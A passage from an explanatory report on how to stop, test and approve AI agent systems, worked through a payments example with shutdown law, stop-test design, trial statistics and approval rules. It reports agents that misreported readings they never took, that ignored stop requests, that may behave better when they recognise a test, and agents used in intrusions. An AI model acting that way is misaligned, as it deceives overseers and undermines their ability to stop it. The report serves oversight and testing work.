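Officials may have the opposite bias. If the public would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice the losses from a needless shutdown, they might give those losses only a tenth of their true weight. They would then order a stop once the chance of disaster reached about 0.5%. They are also likely to know less about the system than its developer does. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and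 when that would be justified.

A government could also abuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised it. The June directive doesn't show that this happened, but abuse is hard to rule out when an order is unpublished. Even an honest and correct order can do damage. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions cause more disruption. Shutting down a model to stop one agent, for instance, could disrupt a hospital that depends on the same model.

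Another view is that liability and contracts are enough, because developers understand their systems better than officials do and have a reason to stop them in time if they expect to pay for the harm. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. If such suits succeed, developers will expect to pay for more of the damage, which would bring the 21% in the example closer to 5%.

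This is a reasonable answer for the payments system, because the likely losses are financial, the parties have contracts, and a court can order repayment. It is much weaker when the harm is irreversible or larger than the company could pay. It also fails when the people harmed don't know whom to sue. The owner of Australia's Medicare statistics portal didn't learn for almost three months that an OpenAI agent had broken in. A court can sometimes order a company to stop, but only after someone has found the problem and brought a case.

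A narrow public power to order a stop is therefore justified for severe harm to outsiders that the developer can't or won't prevent. California's recommendation comes closest to that limit because it would apply when a company refuses to act. The House bill doesn't require a refusal first, but the order must be proportionate and a court can review it. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. That would reduce the risk of error, and publishing a summary of the evidence would make abuse easier to detect.

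None of this gives deployers much protection. Under the House bill, only the company that receives the order can ask the department to reconsider it, and users are entitled only to notice, where practicable. The deployer of the payments system should require its model developer to pass on any such order immediately and say whether it concerns the model's safety or only who may use it. The operator needs that information to decide whether moving to the backup is safe.

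## Testing the stop before release

Contracts and laws can require a working stop, but the deployer has to test the payments system to find out whether it has one. An on-screen message is poor evidence that a stop worked. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test in which someone interrupted a harness during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that the command had "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect.

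### The test matrix

A stop can work in one situation and fail in another, so the assessor should list the situations before choosing trials. In the payments example, they vary in four ways:

| What varies | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Operator's button; cap on first-time accounts; bank suspends the credential; gateway loses contact with the stop service |
| Point in the task | Before the harness calls the model; while the model's output arrives; while a payment awaits approval; between a payment request and the bank's confirmation; during a batch upload; while the harness waits to retry |
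| Load | Idle; 24 payments a minute; 30 a minute with a backlog |
| Failed component | None; gateway; login service; orchestrator; slow bank interface |

That makes 4 × 6 × 3 × 5 = 360 combinations. A few are impossible. For example, the cap can't trip when the gateway has failed, because the gateway keeps the count. About 30 well-chosen trials can cover nearly every possible pair of values, which makes a good first round. The assessor can then add the combinations that look most dangerous, such as an operator's stop during a batch upload at full load with the gateway down.

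Whether a test reveals a fault can depend on which point in the task it checks. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, and put one approval pause in each. All 577 actions due in the same step as the pause went ahead during it, but none of the 331 due in a later step did, so a test that checked only later steps would have found no fault.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends 30 repeats for phases in which the stop may coincide with another event, such as someone approving a payment. Thirty may be too few, because a fault that occurs once in 20 attempts has a 21% chance of not appearing in 30 trials. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web-browsing agents by interrupting them after a set proportion of the task, so that tasks of different lengths are comparable. In the payments system, the assessor could order stops after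 10%, 50% and 90% of a batch.

Heavy load can delay the stop order itself. In pilot runs of *Airlock*, 99% of control commands took effect within about a third of a second. In the main runs, 99% took effect within 2.3 seconds at the busiest site. When the system grew to 63 sites, its central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and harmful actions got through after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. A delay that long would use up most or all of the payments system's 60 seconds.

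Components can also fail permanently, temporarily or intermittently. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) includes all three types and bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. Intermittent faults are the easiest to miss. A login service that fails for a minute every few hours may work in every trial and still be down when the operator needs it.

### What to measure

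The assessor should measure each part of the stop time separately, along with what remains afterwards:

| Measurement | How to take it | Target in the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first forged payment entering the queue to the alarm | 5 minutes |
| Time to decide | From the alarm to the order | 3 minutes |
| Time to transmit | From the order to the gateway's first refusal | 2 seconds |
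| Time to settle | From that refusal to the last payment the bank accepts | Within 60 seconds of the order |
| Actions after the order | Payments in the bank's record | At most 12 |
| Leftovers | Running agents, scheduled payments and working credentials | None, except the read-only credential |
| Share reversed | Suspect payments cancelled or recovered, divided by all suspect payments | 100% of those still in the ten-minute hold |
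| Restart | Invoices paid once, twice or never | Every valid invoice paid once |

Khan defined failure before running the tests and timed each action at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer cancel it. For a payment, the commit point is when the bank accepts the request, so the assessor needs the bank's record as well as the gateway's. *Airlock* reports a similar check, in which agents controlled real lamps and a separate recorder confirmed that all 1,870 lamp changes matched an entry in the system's log.

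The agents' own reports are poor evidence of what they did. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested agents that looked after a simulated crew, and some of them reported readings they had never taken. The study therefore scored the agents on their successful tool calls and the state of the simulator.

If payments are made every 2.5 seconds, a 3-second difference between the gateway's clock and the bank's could make a late payment appear on time. The assessor should measure that difference before the trials.

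Some trials should continue long after the system appears to have stopped, to catch late actions like those Zhu and Wang describe. In the payments system, the assessor should watch until the evening batch would have left and every one-hour credential has expired.

Suppose an operator orders a stop at 15:00. The gateway refuses its first request after 0.9 seconds, the bank accepts one last payment after 1.6 seconds, and the credential stops working after 25 seconds. At 18:00, a payment scheduled that morning leaves the bank. The trial fails because the requirement allows no scheduled payment to remain active. An assessor who stopped observing at 15:10 would have missed that payment and recorded a pass.

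The assessor also needs trials in which nobody orders a stop. Without them, a run that ended because the agent had no more invoices could look like a successful stop. These trials also show how often the mechanism halts legitimate work. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) included such trials among its 300 runs with six models. The harness ended all 120 runs in which it enforced a stop signal, while agents stopped in only 28 of the 120 runs in which the signal was a request. In the 60 runs without a signal, the harness never stopped an agent by mistake.

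The perfect score is unsurprising because the harness's code ended the run whenever the signal appeared. The score confirms that the code worked, but not that a real stop order would reach the harness during an outage.

### Testing the restart

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found no shared benchmark for how well agents recover from a failure. Several studies published that autumn measured some aspects of recovery.

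*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. It ran each of 2,880 trials twice, with and without the fault. Agents completed 83.5% of the runs without the fault. When the fault was added to the trials they had completed, they finished only 46.7%. When the harness simply repeated failed requests, 53.3% of trials ended with a duplicate action. The main study used two small models, so the exact rates may not apply to leading ones, but tests with commercial models showed a similar gap.

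A unique reference prevents duplicates only if the service checks it. In Sah and colleagues' main study, only 3 of 12 services did, and agents that used references recovered every time on those three. *ACRFence* (2026) describes another failure, in which the model restarts from a saved state and may write a different reference for the same transfer, so the bank treats the transfer as a new payment. The payments system's harness should therefore create the reference from the invoice number, and the restart test should check that the model can't change it.

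In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault, including crashes, pauses and failed log writes, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of the simpler designs repeated the action 117 times. The full design never repeated it. This design kept a lasting record of each action, used references that the target service checked and, after a crash, queried the service to find out what had happened. When Xu removed only that last step, there were still no duplicates, but the outcome was uncertain in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action.

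The full design handled about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest one. This may not matter at 24 payments a minute. But when Xu made the full design fail to write its evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, so the assessor should include a full or faulty log disk among the failed components.

Returning agents to an earlier saved state can also make them repeat actions. When *Airlock*'s tests did this with LangGraph, the agents redid 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites other work in which such a rollback caused a double payment.

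In the payments system, the assessor should end a sub-agent's program just after the bank accepts a payment but before the confirmation arrives. After the restart, the bank's record shows whether the system paid each invoice once, twice or never. The assessor should count missed payments as well as duplicates, because a system that made no payments would have no duplicates.

### Five ways to run the tests

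| Method | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Missing owners, shared credentials, two stops that depend on one login service | Faults that appear only when the software runs |
| Simulated tools | Rare timing faults, through thousands of cheap trials | How the real bank behaves |
| Shadow running | Real invoices, real load and false alarms | Whether the bank stops a payment in time |
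| Fault injection | What happens when a chosen part breaks | Faults nobody thought to include |
| Unannounced drills | Whether people notice, decide and act in time | Rare technical faults, because drills are few |

Desk review takes little effort and should come first, but documentation can be misleading. LangGraph's documentation describes its approval feature as pausing the whole workflow, yet in Khan's trials parallel actions still went ahead.

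To test with simulated tools, the assessor replaces the bank with a program that accepts and records payments. If a trial takes six minutes, including the restart, 300 trials take 30 hours and can run over a weekend. The simulated bank should sometimes respond slowly, lose a confirmation or reject a revocation, because one that always responds immediately would make the stop look faster than it is.

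In shadow running, the agents process real invoices while the gateway discards their payments and staff pay suppliers as before. This is the best way to count false stops. But even if the cap causes no false stops in 30 days, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, at 95% confidence.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the method's use on live services to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that deliberately caused failures. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a chosen message between two agents and mark the delay in the ordinary record, so a tester can follow its effects. The deployer should begin with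 a copy of the payments system. It can then test the live system using one-euro payments between its own accounts, with a second person ready to end the test.

An unannounced drill tests detection and decision, the longest parts of the stop time. In the payments example, the deployer could enter forged invoices that name an account it controls. Operators should know that drills happen, but not when. The finance manager and the bank should know the date so that nobody calls the police. An observer should record when the alarm sounds and when the operator orders the stop.

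None of the published tests described here included a real operator on duty. They can help an assessor find technical faults, but the eight minutes for detection and decision will remain a guess until the deployer runs its own drills.

### How many trials are enough

A few successful stops are weak evidence. Let p be the true share of stops that come too late. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no late stop in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

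(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 trials and no late stops, the upper bound on the rate of late stops is about 1%. If 1% of stops were late, a run of 300 with none late would occur only about 5% of the time. Khan uses a different formula that gives a slightly more cautious bound of 1.3% for the same result, so a test report should name its method.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
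|---|---|
| No late stop in 59 trials | 5% |
| No late stop in 300 trials | 1% |
| 1 late stop in 300 trials | 1.6% |
| 2 late stops in 300 trials | 2.1% |

It takes at least 59 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the stop fails less than 5% of the time. If each of those 59 stops is timed, we can also be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions will take no longer than the slowest one measured. This limit is more useful than the average, which a few very slow stops may hardly change.

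A good system that stops late only 1% of the time would still fail the rule of 59 clean trials about 45% of the time. The assessor can instead plan 93 trials and allow one late stop. This supports the same 5% limit, and the good system would pass about 76% of the time.

The assessor has to choose the rule for passing before the trials begin. A system that stops late 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 trials without a late stop, but if the deployer may run the series three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 14%. A late stop should lead to a repair and then a new series of trials.

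### What makes the figures unreliable

The bounds assume independent trials, but repeated tests often resemble one another. Xu's trials all reused 96 recorded model responses containing only 42 distinct requests, and Xu warns that the second operating system was not an independent replication. A common correction is:

effective number of trials = number of trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each batch, and ρ measures how similar the results within a batch are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If 300 trials consist of 30 batches of 10 and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 55 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If ρ is 1, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the bound is about 10%. Because ρ can't be estimated from a record with no failures, a cautious assessor will count each batch as one trial.

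The overall failure rate can also be low even if the stop often fails in one combination. If the 300 trials are split evenly across 30 combinations, each gets only 10. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 26%, and a combination with a 10% failure rate would pass all ten more than a third of the time. The combinations where a failed stop could do the most harm should therefore get more trials than the others.

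Test conditions may also differ from those of a real emergency. Suppose the stop is late half the time when the bank's interface is slow and never otherwise. If the interface is slow in 2% of trials, the stop will be late in 1% of them. But a large fraud may overload the interface. If the interface is slow in 20% of real emergencies, the stop will be late in 10% of them. The assessor should report separate results for normal and faulty conditions, not just a combined rate.

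A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* counted words such as "simulation" in the agents' output as a rough sign of recognition. A model can recognise a test without using such words, so a low count is only mildly reassuring. The assessor should avoid obvious clues, such as suppliers called "Test Ltd", and check whether the agents behave the same way during shadow running.

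A better way to test the gateway and bank stops is to replace the model with a script that requests several payments at once, as fast as the harness permits, and ignores every request to stop. A script can't recognise a test, and it puts more strain on the stop than a cooperative agent would. Khan's tests of the frameworks' controls didn't need a model either. Testing whether the agent will accept a stop does require the real model, so the assessor can't rule out that it recognised the test, however many trials they run.

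Results also go out of date. In Khan's tests, some frameworks cancelled a tool cleanly when it ran in one way but let its action go ahead when the same tool ran on a separate thread. An engineer could make that change to speed up the system without touching the stop. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends rechecking a control whenever the environment changes in a way that could affect how it works. In the payments system, that could mean:

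- After a change of model or prompt, repeat the tests of how the agents respond to a stop and how many payments they request at once.
- After a change to the harness, gateway or bank interface, repeat the full series of stop and restart trials.
- After a change of staff, shifts or alarm screens, repeat the drills.

The test record should name the exact version of each part. The World Economic Forum's playbook already requires a named owner to approve material changes, and that owner can also decide which tests to repeat.

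### Testing the accountability chain

Someone listed in the accountability map may have left the company, and a supplier may have changed its night phone number. The assessor can test the chain in three ways.

The first test is to call the named contact at 03:00 and ask for a specific action, such as pausing a test agent, because someone who answers but has no login can't help. If weekly calls over a year all led to the right action, that would support a failure rate below about 6%. The calls should fall on different nights of the week, because calling only on Tuesdays would test only the people who work on Tuesdays.

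The second test is to revoke a credential through the supplier. The deployer creates a test credential with the same type of access as the real one and asks the bank's night desk to cancel it, using only the contact details in the map. The assessor measures the time from dialling to the first refused payment. The 15 seconds the bank needs for an automatic revocation don't include the time needed to reach a person and prove who is calling.

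The third test is to reconstruct one payment from the logs alone. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers a model for this. It ran five agent systems 275 times, with ten kinds of fault and some fault-free runs, then removed all labels that would have revealed the fault and kept the correct answers in a separate record. Someone who didn't build the payments system could have an hour to work out which employee requested a payment, which agent and model version made it, who approved it and what the approval screen showed. Some payments should be ordinary and others should contain a planted error, so that the investigator can't assume something is wrong.

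These exercises begin with a request, but in a real incident somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI sent its first email. At least one exercise should start with an event, such as the use of a test credential from an unfamiliar address at 22:00. If the bank has agreed to suspend credentials in this situation, the clock should run from that first use until the suspension.

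Drills and calls produce too few results to prove high reliability. If operators stop the system in time in 11 of 12 drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 34%. Drills and calls are more useful for finding a particular weakness, such as an alarm that nobody can hear from the kitchen.

### Signs of a false pass

An assessor should be suspicious of a good result if any of these apply:

- **The system was idle.** With no payments in progress, even a broken stop appears to work.
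- **The test stopped only the faulty agent.** In *Airlock*'s tests of the Agent2Agent protocol, this prevented further harm in just 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read the faulty data. Cancelling every agent worked in all 42 but saved none of the unfinished healthy work.
- **The planned fault may never have occurred.** Xu had to run extra trials because the original records didn't confirm whether responses had been lost or delayed.
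- **The tests used a different version or setup.** *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that 32 stored test results for one way of running its harness no longer matched. Nobody had noticed, because the default tests ran it another way and passed.
- **Someone dismissed an unexplained failure.** One stop test in the same paper failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause remained unknown. Such a failure belongs in the count even if the next run succeeds.
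- **The scoring is wrong.** Munirathinam searched the agents' answers for the word "recuse" to see whether they had noticed a stop signal. The search also matched the name of the test account, "recuse-demo". The mistake came to light because a run without any signal scored as a success.
- **The test has never reported a failure.** Zhu and Wang gave their checking program 44 records that they had altered to contain errors, and it rejected all of them. In the payments system, the assessor can disable the gateway's stop on purpose and confirm that the test fails.

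## Deciding whether the system may run, and for how long

After the tests, someone has to use the findings to decide whether to refuse the payments system, allow it with limits, or allow it as proposed. The decision needs an end date, because the tests cover one version of the system at one time.

### How an average can hide a broken stop

Suppose an assessor scores the payments system out of 100 on each of nine questions, such as who answers for it and whether its stop passed the tests, and the pass mark is an average of 80. The system scores 95 on eight questions but 0 on the stop, because one failed login service disabled both the gateway stop and the bank stop. Its average is 84, so it passes, although the operator may be unable to end a fraud.

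If n questions are weighted equally, a system can fail one completely and still score as much as 1 − 1/n, which is 89% for nine questions. Saxena's checklist has 24 questions, and only one is about shutdown mechanisms. With equal weighting, a deployer that failed that question but answered the other 23 perfectly would score 96%. Saxena calls the questions a minimum but doesn't say what should happen if an answer is no.

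Giving the stop more weight doesn't solve the problem. If it counted for half the total, a system with 95 on everything else could pass with 65 for the stop, which might mean the stop fails one time in three. Averages work for qualities that can make up for one another, such as speed and cost per invoice. An accurate agent needs stopping less often, but its accuracy can't end a fraud already under way.

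The alternative is a list of conditions that the system must meet separately. The drawback is that good systems will sometimes fail by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks has only a 36% chance of passing them all, compared with 74% for six checks. The list should therefore be short. For the payments system, it could be:

1. **Stop.** If either the gateway stop or the bank stop fails, the other still meets the limits of 60 seconds and 12 payments.
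2. **Reach.** The stop covers every agent, queued message and scheduled payment.
3. **Restart.** Payments can't resume until two authorised people have signed the order.
4. **People.** In unannounced drills, operators stop the system before the ten-minute hold on payments ends.
5. **Accountability.** The map covers every hazard, and a named manager has accepted the remaining risk.
6. **Law.** The deployer has met every legal duty that already applies.

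### Refusing, limiting or allowing

If the system meets all six conditions, it may run as proposed. If it fails one, the assessor should ask whether a limit enforced outside the agents would keep the possible loss acceptable.

For example, suppose drills show that operators need 12 minutes to detect a fraud and decide to stop the system, instead of the assumed 8. The stop takes another half minute to take effect, and the hold lasts only 10 minutes, so forged payments would start leaving before the system stopped. The deployer could extend the hold to 15 minutes. Or it could limit the rate to 2 payments a minute, so that even without a hold the loss would be 2 × 2,000 × 12.5 = 50,000 euros. Either change would justify a temporary approval while the operators practise.

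No limit should replace a working stop or a person able to use it. Caps and holds protect against failures that someone foresaw, but people need the stop for the ones no one foresaw. If the stop or the person is missing, the assessor should refuse to let the system run.

The decision can also differ between actions. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether people could undo it, and whether they could realistically review each step. IMDA reports the result:

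| Share of requests | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent acts, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between programs | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes | The agent may not act |

The case study reports the money saved but no error rates, so it shows that the method is workable but not that it is safe. Similar limits in the payments system could let agents pay known accounts on their own, require approval for payments to new ones, and bar agents from ever changing a supplier's bank details.

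### How four existing schemes decide

The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile comes closest to a list of required conditions. It has seven sections. Each phase of the work ends at a gate, and the team has to go back if the system misses any of the criteria. Before release, engineers must have tested pausing the agent, revoking its access and rolling back its work, all in the environment where it will run. The deployment owner and a separate risk owner must both sign. The organisation must be able to intervene "without delay", but the playbook gives no figure and leaves the pass thresholds to the organisation.

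Under IMDA's framework, the organisation first assesses the likelihood and impact of harm. It then limits the agent's tools, autonomy and reach, and judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If a supplier's contract leaves a gap, for example in security, the organisation should reconsider whether the deployment meets its risk tolerance.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, places an initial "go/no-go" decision after the organisation has described the system's context and possible effects. Measurement comes later, so the organisation may not yet have tested whether it can stop the system. For the payments system, this decision could settle whether to build the agents, but not whether to release them. The organisation decides later whether deployment should proceed. By then, it should have shown that the system can fail safely and that the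 remaining risk is within tolerance. It should also have assigned responsibility for deactivating the system.

NIST's *Manage*, a companion guide, recommends weighing the risks against the benefits, considering alternatives that don't use AI, and documenting any risk the organisation accepts. In December, NIST (2026) published a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, so these steps may change.

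Bengio and colleagues include "validated deployment" among their ten principles for agents. Under this principle, deployers set criteria for releasing, updating and retracting an agent, based on its autonomy, its abilities and how sensitive its work is. Outside evaluators then check those criteria in realistic conditions. The principle also calls for reassessing approval while the agent operates.

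| Scheme | Basis for release | Evidence on stopping | Evidence on accountability | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Every criterion at each gate | Tests of pausing, revoking access and rolling back | Named owners and their signatures | Pass thresholds |
| IMDA | Tolerable residual risk | Procedures for taking agents offline | Duties allocated internally and in contracts | What is tolerable |
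| NIST | A first go/no-go, then a decision on deployment | Proof that the system fails safely; a way to deactivate it | Assigned responsibility for deactivation | Risk tolerance and which steps to apply |
| Bengio and colleagues | Criteria suited to the agent and its work | Ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse | Duties divided between companies | The criteria themselves |

A deployer could satisfy any of these schemes by setting itself a weak standard. It should combine the World Economic Forum's gates with measurable limits, such as 60 seconds and 12 payments, and set them before testing begins.

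All four also let the organisation that benefits from the agent decide how much risk is tolerable. That is reasonable when the deployer's own money is at risk, but an unpaid supplier never agreed to the risk. The deployer should therefore set a separate limit for harm to outsiders, such as the longest time an honest supplier may wait for a wrongly held payment, and ask some suppliers whether that limit is acceptable.

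### What trading firms already have to do

Financial regulators have for years required a way to stop fast automated systems. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, showed why such a requirement matters when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the cause in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still contained code that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders activated it. The old code no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending orders to the market. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades.

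Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While the firm was losing money, staff removed the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old code there too. A working stop would have let them halt trading before they looked for the cause.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, sets rules for investment firms that trade with algorithms:

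- **Kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.
- **Release.** The firm tests the algorithm away from live trading. A person chosen by senior management authorises its release, which begins with preset limits, for example on the value and number of orders.
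- **Yearly review.** The firm assesses itself and writes a validation report, which senior management approves. Its stress tests use twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to the market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify each year that the firm's controls comply with the rule, which makes it harder for senior managers to deny responsibility for them. But the certification is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The rule was already in force when Knight lost its money, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it.

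Controls can also work only partly. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the rest.

Much of this applies to the payments system. The deployer can name one person to authorise release, start with low limits and test at double the normal load. Double the load is 48 payment requests a minute, and the gateway rejects any above 30, so the stop has to work while requests are being rejected.

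The kill function carries over less well to AI agents. Trading orders have a standard form and go to a limited number of venues, which can cancel them until someone accepts the trade. An agent may send emails, change records and start other agents, and no single command cancels all of that. A regulator can also inspect trading firms and demand their reports, but perhaps nobody outside the company will ever ask to see the assessment of a payments agent.

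### Who should assess

The people who built the payments system know it best, but they also want it released. NIST recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. The head of accounts payable could own the deployment, and the head of risk could own the risk. The assessor should report to the head of risk, and neither owner should be able to approve the system alone.

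A small company may need to hire an outside assessor. The assessor will be independent of the project team, but has a reason to be lenient if they depend on the company for future work. The contract should therefore guarantee payment whatever the result and let the assessor choose the tests.

An assessor can't rely on what developers publish. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, examined public information about 30 widely used agents. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only 4 had published evaluations of their safety as agents. Some had no documented way to stop them. The index measures only disclosure, since a developer may have run tests without publishing them. But a deployer can't use results it hasn't seen, so it should make access to them a condition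 of purchase.

Two leading developers have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

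OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements should give outsiders better evidence than a developer's own summary. A deployer reading one of the reports should still check what the evaluators were allowed to examine and whether the developer removed anything. The reports cover the developers' models and practices, not whether a deployer's own gateway closes or its night operator answers the phone, so they don't replace an assessment of the payments system.

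### Granting autonomy in stages

A new system has no record in real use, so it should start with less autonomy than its deployer eventually wants. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, did this with programming agents. According to IMDA, GovTech first gave the agents only to its own staff, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect approved tools. It then began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

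The payments system could go through four stages. The last column assumes that stopping takes 8.5 minutes and that the hold on payments fails.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Payments a minute | Possible loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare payments that the gateway discards | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | One sub-agent pays known accounts | 2 | 34,000 |
| 3 | Two sub-agents pay known accounts | 12 | 204,000 |
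| 4 | Four sub-agents pay all accounts, with approval for new ones | 24 | 408,000 |

Before the system moves up a stage, the deployer should require a month without an incident, a successful stop and restart at the current stage, a drill with forged invoices, and new signatures. The month isn't enough by itself, because it may mean only that no one tried a forgery. Moving down should be easier. Bengio and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services scheme in which a system automatically loses autonomy when it detects a security event. The gateway could likewise return the payments system to stage 2 after an alarm, without waiting for a meeting.

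The effort spent assessing an agent should also match its risk. IMDA reports that the drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, while those at the highest must wait for software that enforces the company's rules as the agent runs. This leaves assessors more time for the agents that could do the most harm.

### When an approval ends

IMDA recommends a new review after changes to the technology, the business, the system's performance or the law. A small change to the instructions may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. The payments system's approval should lapse if the deployer adds a tool, changes the model, raises the rate or loses a named owner, or if a stop fails for reasons nobody can explain. Small changes can add up, so the deployer could require a full review after every five of them.

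An agent can also change without anyone altering it. As Bengio and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when approved. The deployer should regularly repeat a fixed set of tests on the agent, with its accumulated memory in place, and compare the results with those from the original assessment.

A fixed end date means the system is reassessed even if nobody notices that something has changed. Three months is a sensible first term for the payments system, and a reasonable maximum is a year, the interval in the trading rules. The bank credential can expire on the same day, so that the system can't keep running if everyone forgets the review. The reassessment should start a month before that date, since an unplanned expiry would delay 1,440 payments an hour.

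Two people can sign a restart after the system has been stopped, but if its approval has been withdrawn, it must pass a new assessment before they can sign. Granting approval takes both the deployment owner and the risk owner, but either should be able to withdraw it alone.

A deployer may come to depend on the agents too heavily to withdraw approval. If a clerk needed two minutes for each of the payments system's 34,560 daily payments, replacing the agents would take 144 people working eight-hour days. IMDA also warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand. The deployer should therefore have a fallback before release, such as ordinary software that pays invoices matching a purchase order and a known account, with people handling the urgent exceptions.

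The World Economic Forum recommends that a company permanently retiring a system revoke its authority, remove its credentials and hand its tasks to people or a successor. For this system, that includes cancelling scheduled payments and redirecting the inbox that receives invoices. Someone also has to keep the logs and answer later complaints, because a supplier may discover a missing payment months after the last agent is shut down.

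### Whether the assessment becomes paperwork

These assessments can become a formality. Teams may learn which answers get a system approved, managers may sign because the previous manager signed, and a complete file may make people less careful. The World Economic Forum warns that people who frequently check an agent's actions can start approving them routinely, and the same could happen to people who approve whole systems. Knight's loss shows that a firm can be subject to a detailed rule and still lack effective controls.

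Shorter forms would help a little, but it would be better to base the decision on demonstrations and use the file only to record what happened. A page saying that the stop works is easy to copy from last year's file, but a stop is much harder to fake when the assessor orders it without warning, at full load and with the gateway disabled, while watching the bank's own record.

The deployer can also check the assessors. If one system in five had a serious fault, an assessor who examined 20 systems properly would have only about a 1% chance of finding nothing to refuse or limit. An unbroken run of approvals therefore suggests that the assessor is missing faults, unless teams have been fixing them before they apply. To find out which, the deployer can occasionally submit a test system with its stop secretly disabled. If the assessor approves it, the deployer should suspend new approvals and recheck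 the systems that assessor has already approved.
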